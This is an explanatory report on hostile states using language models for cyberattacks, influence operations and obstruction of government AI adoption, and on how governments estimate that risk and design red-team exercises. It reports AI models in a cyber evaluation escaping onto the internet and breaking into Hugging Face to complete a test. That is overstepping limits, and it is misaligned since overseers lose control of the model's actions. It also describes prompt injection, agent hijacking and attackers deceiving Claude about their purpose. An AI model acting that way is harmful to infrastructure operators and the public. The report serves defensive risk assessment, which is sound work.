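# Hostile states' use of language models against government AI adoption, critical infrastructure and public opinion, and how governments assess it

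## The threat and the terms needed to assess it

A large language model, or model, is an AI system trained on text that can write, translate, program and, with suitable software, carry out tasks. These abilities are useful to ministries and water companies, but also to foreign states that want to harm them. A hostile state may want to hinder a rival government's AI adoption, which is the uptake of AI by public bodies. It may want to attack critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. It may also want to sway the rival's public through an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to shape opinion, which is covert when the sponsor hides its role.

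There are recent cases for each aim, though some fit only partly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the nearest case to an attack on adoption, the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Accounts probably run from China blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, a complaint about building AI infrastructure rather than about government use of AI. On infrastructure, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unnamed actors were using AI-written scripts to probe industrial computers at American sites. On public opinion, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become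 Japan's prime minister.

The infrastructure case shows why an assessor has to judge attribution and uplift separately. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation, with a stated level of confidence. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. The NSA and its partners reported the use of AI against Siemens equipment but named no state. An advisory first issued four months earlier, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), points to Iran. Neither report supports the combined claim that a state used AI to attack American plants.

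### Models and agents

A model by itself only produces text, so someone who asks it for a deceptive email or code still has to send the email or run the code. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. The connecting software gives the model a goal, runs whatever command the model writes in reply, returns the result as text, and repeats this until the task ends or somebody stops it.

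Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare AI agents with older tools for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in practice. The older tools have a fixed list of actions and a configured scope, and few people have the skill to run them. Agents loosen all of these limits. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, the effects are open-ended, and people with much less training can take part. Each change has a precedent. Metasploit, a well-known collection of ready-made attack programs, also opened the work to more people, but its contents were curated and a human operator chose the target. Happe and colleagues argue that the combination is new, because earlier tools that lacked one limit had others to compensate.

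Many AI agents pause for a person's approval before a risky step. This helps a well-meaning operator prevent accidents, but it does not stop a hostile operator, who can approve every step.

### Who can see and stop misuse

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and control over the model depends on who holds them. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send their requests over the internet. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, and because every request and answer passes through those computers, it can also scan the traffic for signs of abuse, close accounts and warn victims.

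An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without sending requests to the developer. The developer therefore can't cut off a user by closing an account, and it can't recall copies. Users can also retrain the model. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected that propagandists might retrain a smaller model for their own purposes, at less cost than building a large one.

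The Takaichi campaign shows that a provider's refusal to help may not stop an influence operation. ChatGPT refused to help with the user's draft plan, which included negative comments online, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and anger over American tariffs. About two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" that had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, the operators used against Takaichi.

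The refusal denied the operators one tool but did not stop them. OpenAI found the campaign's posts because the user edited the status report on a hosted model. Investigators learned from it which hashtags the campaign had launched, searched for them, and found matching posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. If the user had done the editing on an open-weight model too, OpenAI would not have had this lead. The evidence was also weaker than what a provider gets when its own model writes the posts. With Rybar, a media network of Russian origin, for example, OpenAI could match comments on X and Telegram directly to text that ChatGPT had generated.

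A provider that hosts a model can notice misuse, but sometimes it notices late. Users can lie about their purpose. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes state-sponsored hackers who told the model Claude that they were testing defences. Users can also spread the work over several companies' models, so that each company sees only its own share. Operators who could use open-weight models do not always do so. The groups behind the two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and OpenAI could not tell why they preferred it to a Chinese model. A tally of cases from company reports therefore includes only operators who chose a hosted model and got caught, so it may be a poor guide to how much misuse there is.

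Open-weight models used to matter less for break-ins, because only the strongest hosted models could drive an autonomous attack. But Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models that run locally achieved competitive results. Propaganda has always required less capable models. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist who relies on a model needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the text, and an audience that it affects. Open weights make it impossible to intervene by restricting access, but social media companies can still disrupt distribution. The Chinese user reported that they removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days.

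### Office networks and industrial control systems

An office network carries information such as email, payroll and customer records. An industrial control system consists of the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Engineers call the first information technology (IT) and the second operational technology (OT). An intruder in a water company's control system might stop the water, while one on its office network might steal customer data or halt billing without interrupting the supply.

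Much industrial equipment is controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and switches the equipment on and off. In a water storage tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level and the PLC continuously compares the reading with limits set by an engineer. It starts the pump when the level is too low and stops it when the tank is full, usually with nobody watching. Someone who can read the PLC's memory can learn how the plant works, and someone who can write to it can change how the pump runs by altering the limits or the program. According to NSA and its partners, the possible results of unauthorised access include interrupted production, damaged equipment, injury to staff if an intruder tampers with safety shutdowns, and failures at other sites that depend on the plant.

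For this reason the agencies advise owners to put a buffer zone between the office and industrial networks, to use one-way gateways where data must leave the plant, and to make sure no PLC is reachable from the internet. In practice, the separation is often incomplete. An outside contractor may have remote access to a controller, and the owner may not realise that the equipment is exposed. An attacker who finds such a controller does not need to go through the office network.

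Industrial equipment is also easily disrupted. Happe and colleagues note that even a network scanner, a routine tool in an office, could have catastrophic effects in a power plant. Much testing therefore has to take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where people can try out attacks safely. A reader told that "hackers breached a water utility" also needs to know whether they reached the office network or the industrial one, and whether they could only read from the controllers or also write to them.

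### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and plain failures

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divides the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure into three categories. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, set them out in guidance in December 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises that guidance.

In attacks using AI, the attacker uses it to automate, plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack, for instance by writing messages that trick an employee into revealing sensitive information. Attacks targeting AI systems are aimed at the defender's AI. They include data poisoning (planting material in a model's training data to change how it behaves) and agent hijacking (hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it serves the attacker). Failures in design and implementation are malfunctions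 that happen without an attacker, because someone planned, built or ran an AI system badly. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* gives two common examples, brittleness (the system breaks down in unfamiliar conditions) and inscrutability (nobody can follow how the system works). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, DHS kept the same categories in a later voluntary framework for infrastructure companies.

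DHS drew up this scheme for infrastructure, and it only partly covers the three hostile aims. It leaves out covert campaigns to sway the public, and attempts to hinder adoption can fall into more than one of its categories. For example, a state that poisons the data behind a ministry's AI assistant is attacking an AI system, while one that only publicises the assistant's genuine mistakes is exploiting a design failure. Securing the software would not prevent that kind of publicity. The categories are still useful because sabotage and bad engineering can produce the same symptoms, so investigators have to rule out an ordinary fault before blaming a foreign state for a malfunction.

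### What "red team" can mean

A red team plays the adversary to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The term covers several different jobs, so an official who commissions one job may receive another.

In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation with its permission. Its members might send deceptive emails to staff, get into the office network and see how far they can go before anyone notices. They learn about that organisation's people, systems and alarms at the time of the test.

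AI developers use the same words for testing a model. Their testers try to get help that the model should refuse, or plant instructions in a document to see whether an agent follows them. The findings apply to one version of the model with one set of safeguards and may not hold after the next release.

Military and intelligence staffs use the term in an older sense. Their analysts play the role of the hostile government and work out what it would want, what it would spend, when it would act and how it would respond to countermeasures. This produces plausible plans but doesn't show that any of them would work on real machines.

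Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival could use a model to cut off a city's water. Strategists can judge whether the rival would want to, and in what circumstances. Model testers can find out whether a particular model would supply the help the attack requires. Finding out whether the attack would succeed requires testing the utility itself or a copy of its equipment on a cyber range. A reassuring result from the model testers is weak evidence that the city is safe if they tried only hosted models, since the rival could use an open-weight one.

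### From forecasts to working agents

Researchers predicted much of this early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered technology that was available or plausible within five years. Its argument was largely about cost. Attackers had to choose between scale and effect, because a mass email is cheap but fools few people, while a message tailored to one victim works better but takes skilled labour. If AI did that labour, attackers would no longer have to choose. The paper expected more attackers, more targets, and attacks that were better aimed and harder to attribute. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues applied similar reasoning to propaganda. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and allow larger campaigns. Because a model can word every message differently, they also expected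 investigators to lose the copied phrases that had often exposed earlier operations.

Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers at first used models mostly to speed up routine work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and drafting deceptive messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. This changed with the development of agents. In 2024 developers found easier ways to connect models to tools, and in 2025 prototypes built on models that reason step by step matched junior penetration testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign of September 2025. By July 2026 Happe and colleagues could cite a ransomware operation that a model had carried out from start to finish.

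Agents have also changed what investigators can infer from an intrusion about who carried it out. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk actors from the rest. CyberScoop, reporting on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), went further and said that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals. If so, a sophisticated break-in is now weaker evidence that a state was responsible.

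## Stating the threat and estimating the risk

The claim that a hostile state might use AI against a rival is too vague to test. "Might" is consistent with any outcome, and "use AI" covers everything from translating an email to running an intrusion. An assessor can make the claim testable by specifying six things: the actor, its aim, the model it can get, the target, the effect, and what the actor could do without the model. The table lists these for three invented threats, one for each hostile aim.

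| Part | Infrastructure | Government AI adoption | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A military hacking unit | A contractor paid by a ministry | A state propaganda agency |
| Aim | Put pressure on the government in a crisis | Delay a tax office's AI assistant | Discredit a candidate |
| Model | An open-weight model, retrained so that it no longer refuses | A hosted model, through false accounts | An open-weight model on the agency's own machines |
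| Target | Water utilities serving under 50,000 people | Legislators who fund the assistant | Voters in one region |
| Effect | At least one utility loses supply for 12 hours within two years | The launch slips by six months | A national newspaper repeats a planted claim |
| Without the model | The unit could attack two utilities at once, not ten | The contractor could send the same complaints, but more slowly | The agency could run 50 accounts, not 2,000 |

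The infrastructure claim is wrong if two years pass and no small utility loses its supply to such an attack. It is also wrong if the unit could have attacked ten utilities at once with the tools it already had. In that case the country has a problem with its water companies, but AI did not create it. Events can settle the first question, but the second requires other evidence, such as controlled comparisons of teams working with and without a model.

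"Hostile state" is too broad for the first row, because skill varies between states and between units within them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a five-step scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They put sabotage of infrastructure on the fourth step and leave out hobbyists, who generally can't attack such targets. They don't list intent separately, because they infer it from who the attacker is and how it attacks. That works for a ransomware gang, which wants money, but less well for a state, so the state's aim needs its own row. An intruder in a power company's network, for example, may be stealing designs or holding access for use in a war. GAO cites a February 2024 advisory that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were seeking footholds in infrastructure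 networks for use in a major crisis or conflict.

The last row is easy to leave out. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a Microsoft-funded workshop, points out that adding AI does not necessarily create a new threat, because capable hackers already attack infrastructure. An assessor therefore needs a baseline of the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues took theirs mostly from incidents in the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. They note that as late as May 2024, the model GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. More recent incidents make a poor baseline because the attackers may well have had a useful model.

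### What American agencies left out

The US government has tried to assess these risks across its whole infrastructure. An October 2023 executive order gave the nine federal agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors 90 days to report on AI risks in those sectors. GAO checked the 17 resulting assessments against six activities it had drawn from federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 | What was missing |
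|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one gave a likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify protective measures | 16 | One had none |
| Match measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies had listed dangers and possible remedies without working out which dangers were largest. Without that, an agency can't say which measure to fund first, and GAO gave the missing risk levels as one reason for the poor matching in the last row. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable but did not say what they were.

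The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on a fast-changing technology. DHS was partly responsible, because its template had not asked agencies for likelihoods or levels of risk, or to match measures to risks. In August 2024 it issued a better template, which covered how to match measures to risks and suggested using percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the new version still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. Some agencies were also vague about which kind of AI they meant. Crichton and colleagues could not tell from the Department of Energy's summary whether the systems it discussed for controlling energy infrastructure were generative models or older kinds of AI.

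In December 2024 GAO recommended that DHS fill the gaps quickly. DHS agreed and set a target date of 31 March 2025. Ten days before that date, a new executive order led to a review of infrastructure policy, including the 2024 memorandum that sets out the agencies' duties. DHS says nobody can develop sector assessments until the review ends. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new target of 31 March 2027.

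Other sources of information have also shrunk. CISA has dropped six free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is rebuilding after staff cuts and will spend a year reviewing its capabilities. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) found that the two agencies responsible for food and agriculture fell short on five of 16 legal requirements. All five concerned information sharing or emergency preparedness, and both agencies cited a lack of money and staff. Assessors who need likelihoods soon will probably have to estimate them without waiting for DHS.

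### RAND's method for DHS

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed a method for DHS to assess emerging technologies of any kind. Gerstein and Leidy applied it to AI and infrastructure in 2024, in a report that NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* summarises. *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (Gerstein, 2025) applies the same method to crimes against children in immersive online worlds.

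The method has two stages. The analyst first judges how available a technology will be over the next ten years, using five factors:

- the maturity of the science and technology
- use cases, demand and market forces
- the resources it takes
- policy, legal, ethical and regulatory obstacles
- how easily people can get hold of it

In the second stage, which is conventional, the analyst writes scenarios, each made up of a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* defines risk assessment as integrating the same three kinds of information. The first stage adds timing. In a companion study of drone swarms, described in Counter-IED Report's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, RAND split the next ten years into years zero to three, three to five, and five to ten.

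The five factors help assess the third row of the threat statement, the model that the actor can get. Nearly all of them favour a state that wants to retrain an open-weight model. The technology exists, the cost is within the state's budget, the target country's laws do not bind it, and anyone can download the files. The factors look less favourable for a small water utility that wants AI for its own defence. Crichton and colleagues found that differences in resources strongly affect which infrastructure companies can adopt AI and manage its risks.

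The method needs two additions before it can answer the question about uplift. First, the analyst has to ask what the attacker would have achieved without AI, because describing an attack's threat, vulnerability and consequence does not settle that. Second, the analyst should redo the first stage whenever much stronger models appear, because forecasts of availability go out of date. The 2024 report expected AI to remain "narrow", meaning limited to particular tasks, for the whole decade. That already looks too cautious, since a single model can now draft propaganda, write software and do most of the work of an intrusion.

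Risk estimates also need a source for their probabilities. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) set out an earlier method for DHS, designed partly to answer GAO's criticisms of the department's strategic reviews in 2010 and 2014. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) had already acknowledged that the scarcity of past attacks complicates estimates of terrorism risk. It advised estimating the risk anyway and being open about the uncertainty. It suggested structured expert judgement, game theory (which models how attacker and defender respond to each other) and Bayesian methods (which start from a rough estimate and revise it as evidence comes in).

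### An invented example of expected loss

The simplest way to combine threat, vulnerability and consequence is to multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the cost of a success, which gives the expected annual loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile state makes 20 attempts a year to attack a country's water utilities, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. Suppose also that language models would double the attempts and raise the success rate to 3%.

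- Without models: 20 × 0.02 × $5 million = $2 million
- With models: 40 × 0.03 × $5 million = $6 million

The $4 million rise has three parts.

- Volume: 20 extra attempts at the old success rate, 20 × 0.02 × $5 million = $2 million
- Skill: one more percentage point of success on the original 20 attempts, 20 × 0.01 × $5 million = $1 million
- Interaction: one more percentage point on the 20 extra attempts, 20 × 0.01 × $5 million = $1 million

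The interaction arises because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed, and it affects what a defence is worth. A measure that cuts attempts back to 20 saves $3 million, while one that cuts the success rate back to 2% saves $2 million. Adding the two savings gives $5 million, which is more than the $4 million that models added, because the sum counts the interaction twice. A test that measures only skill, with attempts held at 20, would capture only $1 million of the $4 million.

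Murray and colleagues express the same two effects as ratios. They call the growth in attacks "volume uplift", which is 2 here, and the growth in the success rate "efficacy uplift", which is 1.5. Multiplying them gives the threefold rise in loss. They also separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes, and allow AI to change the damage per successful attack, which the invented example holds fixed.

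They break the success rate down further. In their models, an attacker has to succeed at every step, from getting in to causing the damage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. A rise from 2% to 3% therefore requires improvement at only one difficult step, say from 40% to 60%. If attackers already succeed at a step 95% of the time, even a perfect AI model raises the overall chance by only about a twentieth of its previous value. So an impressive demonstration of AI on one step of an attack may imply a large increase in risk or a very small one, depending on whether that step was holding attackers back.

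The expected loss of $2 million a year without models is an average. Most years would cost nothing, and the rest would cost $5 million or more. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 33% without models to 70% with them, which may mean more to a minister than the average. But independence is doubtful for a state, which may hold back for years and then attack many utilities in one week through the same weakness. In that case, the assessor would do better to estimate the probability of a crisis and the loss in a crisis separately.

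Multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. If the success rate with models could be anywhere from 1% to 6%, an honest estimate gives the loss as a range, from $2 million to $12 million. At the bottom of that range, models have made no difference to the total.

Murray and colleagues show how wide the disagreement can be. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated AI's effect in one of the study's nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. To scale up the study, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and they relied on these simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, including both infrastructure scenarios. Where both groups gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

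The models of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The loss fell for state espionage. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The researchers describe all the figures as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method is more useful than the results because it lets experts see exactly which number they disagree about.

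Governments have to make decisions before better risk estimates are available. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) accept that nobody knows the precise capabilities or timing of AI-enabled attacks, and offer questions to help officials plan responses in advance through diplomacy, law enforcement, military action and other means. A rough range of risk estimates can be enough for this planning if the same response makes sense at both ends of the range.

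Murray and colleagues convert every kind of harm into money for simplicity. Money is a better measure of the damage from a flooded pumping station than of the harm from a smear campaign. For influence operations and delays to AI adoption, an assessor can still compare outcomes with and without a model, but measure the effect in its own unit, such as months of delay.

### What each kind of evidence can show

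The evidence for such estimates is thin. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much each helps show that a state used a model and that the model made a difference.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Its author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government advisories | What happened to victims, and sometimes which state did it | Often the model's role, and the secret grounds for blaming a state | Getting owners to act; choosing when to accuse a rival |
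| 2. Controlled tests | How much a model changes success or speed under set conditions | Whether any state does this, and how often | A developer may want a reassuring result, an outside tester a striking one |
| 3. Providers' misuse reports | What users asked for and what the model produced | Other companies' models, undetected users, and often the harm done | Looking vigilant; showing off a powerful product |
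| 4. Security firms' research | Malicious software and traces on customers' networks | Victims who are not customers, and usually the attacker's prompts | Selling protection |
| 5. Press leaks | What governments or companies have kept quiet | Context, and a way to check the document | The leaker's motive; the outlet's wish for a story |

Advisories come first because the agencies that issue them can combine victims' reports with intelligence that companies lack, and because several agencies often sign the same text. They are authoritative only on what they state, so an assessor can't treat the Siemens and Iranian advisories together as proof that a state used AI in an attack.

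Controlled tests come second because they are the only entry in the table that measures uplift directly. They provide no evidence of a state's intentions, and a cyber-range result applies to a real plant only as far as the simulation resembles it. An advisory and a controlled test together cover most of the threat statement, since the advisory describes the event and the test measures the difference a model makes.

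Providers' reports are the best source on how someone used a model, because the provider can read the conversation. They are weaker on uplift. We can't tell from Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work in the 2025 spying campaign whether the hackers would have failed without Claude or only taken longer. Anthropic's interest is also mixed, since publishing the figure reveals that its safeguards failed but also promotes what its model can do.

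Security firms can find attacks made with any model because they examine evidence from the victims. But they may have to guess at AI's role from the style of the code, and a skilled programmer can also write tidy code. Leaks are the weakest source because outsiders can seldom check them, although an authentic and complete document could be better evidence than any advisory.

Before counting sources, an assessor should find out where each one got its facts. GAO took its examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting. In one, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. If a security firm describes an attack and GAO repeats it, that is one source. A lack of reported incidents is also hard to interpret. Crichton and colleagues found no established channel for sharing information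 about AI incidents, and no clear view of which incidents a company should report.

### Why providers' reports say little about open-weight models

A provider can't see how people use open-weight models on computers it doesn't control. It learns of this use only by luck, as OpenAI did from the Takaichi user's status reports.

This can make trends in the reports misleading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that states run 100 operations with models each year and that providers catch half of those on hosted models. In the first year 60 operations use hosted models, so the reports describe 30. In the second year half of those 60 switch to open-weight models, so the reports describe 15. Misuse would appear to have halved, although states still ran 100 operations. Stricter enforcement could itself cause the switch, so a provider's reported misuse might fall because its most careful adversaries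 had moved to models it can't monitor.

Companies that sell hosted models also compete with open-weight models, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of open-weight models. Better evidence would come from seized computers, traces left on victims' networks, or tests of the open-weight models themselves. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a hosted model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. That is a sensible assumption for a well-funded state, provided the assessor doesn't treat this assumed capability as evidence that the state has used it.

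## Designing and running a government red-team exercise

A government that lacks evidence about a threat can produce some by having a red team play the attacker. Organisers have to choose a question, a kind of exercise, an authority and rules of engagement, a team, a comparison group and a way of scoring. Afterwards they have to report the results and get the weaknesses fixed. They should plan all of this before the first attack, because they can't repair some omissions later. For example, if every team had a model, the organisers can't tell what the model contributed.

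### The question

A red-team exercise should address a question that comes from a pending decision, such as whether to pay for new defences at small water utilities. It should fill in the part of the six-part threat statement that is most uncertain and matters most to that decision.

Organisers sometimes use a harmless stand-in when the real question is too dangerous to test openly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in a 2024 pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to NIST (2025), testers tried to make one application reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel assistant state falsehoods with confidence. These tasks allowed members of the public to take part safely and NIST to publish its instructions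 in full. But developers probably guard dangerous information far more carefully than television plots, so a high success rate with spoilers is weak evidence about whether a hostile state could extract the information it would want.

No government appears to have published an exercise on how an adversary would hinder AI adoption. The nearest public case is a discussion exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the purpose was to learn how to strengthen American cyber defences. Defense One (2026) lists attacks using stolen credentials, interference with logistics systems and a misinformation campaign. The last scenario included a prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. Such attacks might make officials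 distrust an AI system they already use. Delaying a system's launch is a different problem, and a rival could do it without touching any software.

A government could run the exercise as a role-play. Each attacking team would play a foreign ministry's contractor, with a fixed budget and orders to delay a tax office's AI assistant. Another team would play the tax office and the legislators who fund it. Some attacking teams would have a language model and others would not, and judges would estimate the delay in months. All the messages would have to stay inside the exercise, because a government that sent invented complaints to real legislators would be running an influence operation against its own public.

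### The kind of exercise

| Kind | What it can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Live attack on an organisation's networks | Can attackers get in, and does anyone notice? | It may disrupt real services |
| Attack on a copy of the equipment | Could an intruder damage the plant? | The copy may differ from the real plant |
| Attack on a model | Will the model give help that it should refuse? | It says little about harm in the world |
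| Randomised comparison | How much difference does a model make? | It needs many teams |
| Tabletop (a crisis played out in discussion) | How would officials decide? | It tests no machines |

Eligible Receiver 97, which the US Defense Department ran in 1997, is the best-known live exercise. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents and a published history. A red team from the NSA played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. The first phase covered infrastructure, including power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities. In the second, the red team targeted the telephone, fax and computer networks of the military's Pacific Command and then those of the Pentagon. A third phase, not publicly known until 2018, added physical attacks, including a hijacking at sea staged by role-players.

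The red team used ordinary equipment and tools common on the internet, yet it got far enough into military networks to seriously degrade command and control. Keith Abernethy, its chief targeting officer, recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. The evidence on power systems is weaker because one of the exercise documents describes fictional attacks on them, so anyone citing the exercise should distinguish the real intrusions from the scripted ones.

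Tabletop exercises are cheaper and can include people who would never do hands-on testing. RAND's "Day After" exercises place senior officials in a crisis and ask them to recommend a response. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs for the Pentagon between January and June 1995. The scenario, which the organisers refined after each run, was a future conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. They looked for agreement among participants on how serious the threat was, but found none. They also noticed that the more time people spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw. A tabletop is a poor way to measure a threat because taking part may itself make people more worried.

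RAND has revived the format for exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. RAND says participants in the current series play the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. A simulated national security adviser leads the meeting, and the committee weighs options from its staff and makes a recommendation to the president.

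The scenario closest to a hostile state's use of AI in cyberattacks is Cyber Surprise, in which China unexpectedly takes the lead. Girven, a RAND researcher, announced a report on it but gave no results. RAND has published findings from other scenarios, and these suggest what an exercise of that kind should vary:

- **Who is responsible.** Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else.
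- **How much time is left.** Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedure.
- **How much AI adds.** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, held ten exercises on AI-made biological threats with 119 participants. Recommendations depended partly on whether people saw AI as a game changer or as something that merely strengthens existing threats.

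An organiser could run Cyber Surprise with firm evidence against China for one group and ambiguous evidence for another. If both groups chose the same response, faster attribution would be less useful than its supporters think. European governments have also begun to use the format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

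### Authority and rules of engagement

Someone with legal authority over each target has to approve the exercise in writing. Approval is simple for a ministry's own network and harder for infrastructure, which private companies often own and outside contractors often maintain. A single agency seldom has all the necessary skills. The US government set up the TRAINS Taskforce to run joint national-security tests of AI, and NIST lists its members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; DHS; and the National Institutes of Health.

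Confusion over who has authority can itself be a finding. During Eligible Receiver, Major General Byron of the Marine Corps noted that it was hard to tell crime from a directed attack, and therefore hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond. He also complained that the exercise's design had limited the role of the joint staff's planners. Organisers should give a role to every office that would have one in the real crisis.

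Rules of engagement specify which systems the red team may attack, when and by what means. They also cover who can stop the exercise, how the team must treat personal data, and what it should do if it finds a real intruder. Organisers have to decide whether to warn the defenders. A surprise attack is a better test of whether anyone notices, but staff are more likely to shut down a real service in response.

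Such rules are routine in computer security but much less common in AI testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client normally settle the rules. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component.

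Written rules may not be enough when the red team uses AI agents. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cyber evaluation had found a way onto the internet. The models then used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because that helped them complete the test. Organisers should therefore cut every route from the test network to the outside and keep a person ready to shut the agent down.

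### The team

The team should resemble the actor in the threat statement. Professional intruders can imitate a military hacking unit, but they may be poor at imitating a propaganda agency, because that takes people who understand the target audience.

NIST's pilot, by contrast, recruited from the public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, explain that any adult living in the United States could join the online exercise, which ran in September and October 2024 and enrolled 457 people. Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that organised it with NIST, wanted a wider range of testers than AI companies employ, since a company's staff may share its blind spots. A diverse crowd is good at finding unexpected failures, but its success rate can't be used to estimate what a trained state unit could do.

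The organisers then chose a smaller team from the top 30 scorers for a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. One invitee, who had a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that testers could often get around the safeguards with ordinary language. Computing credentials are evidently a poor way to select testers, and a qualifying round can find people whom a search of CVs would miss.

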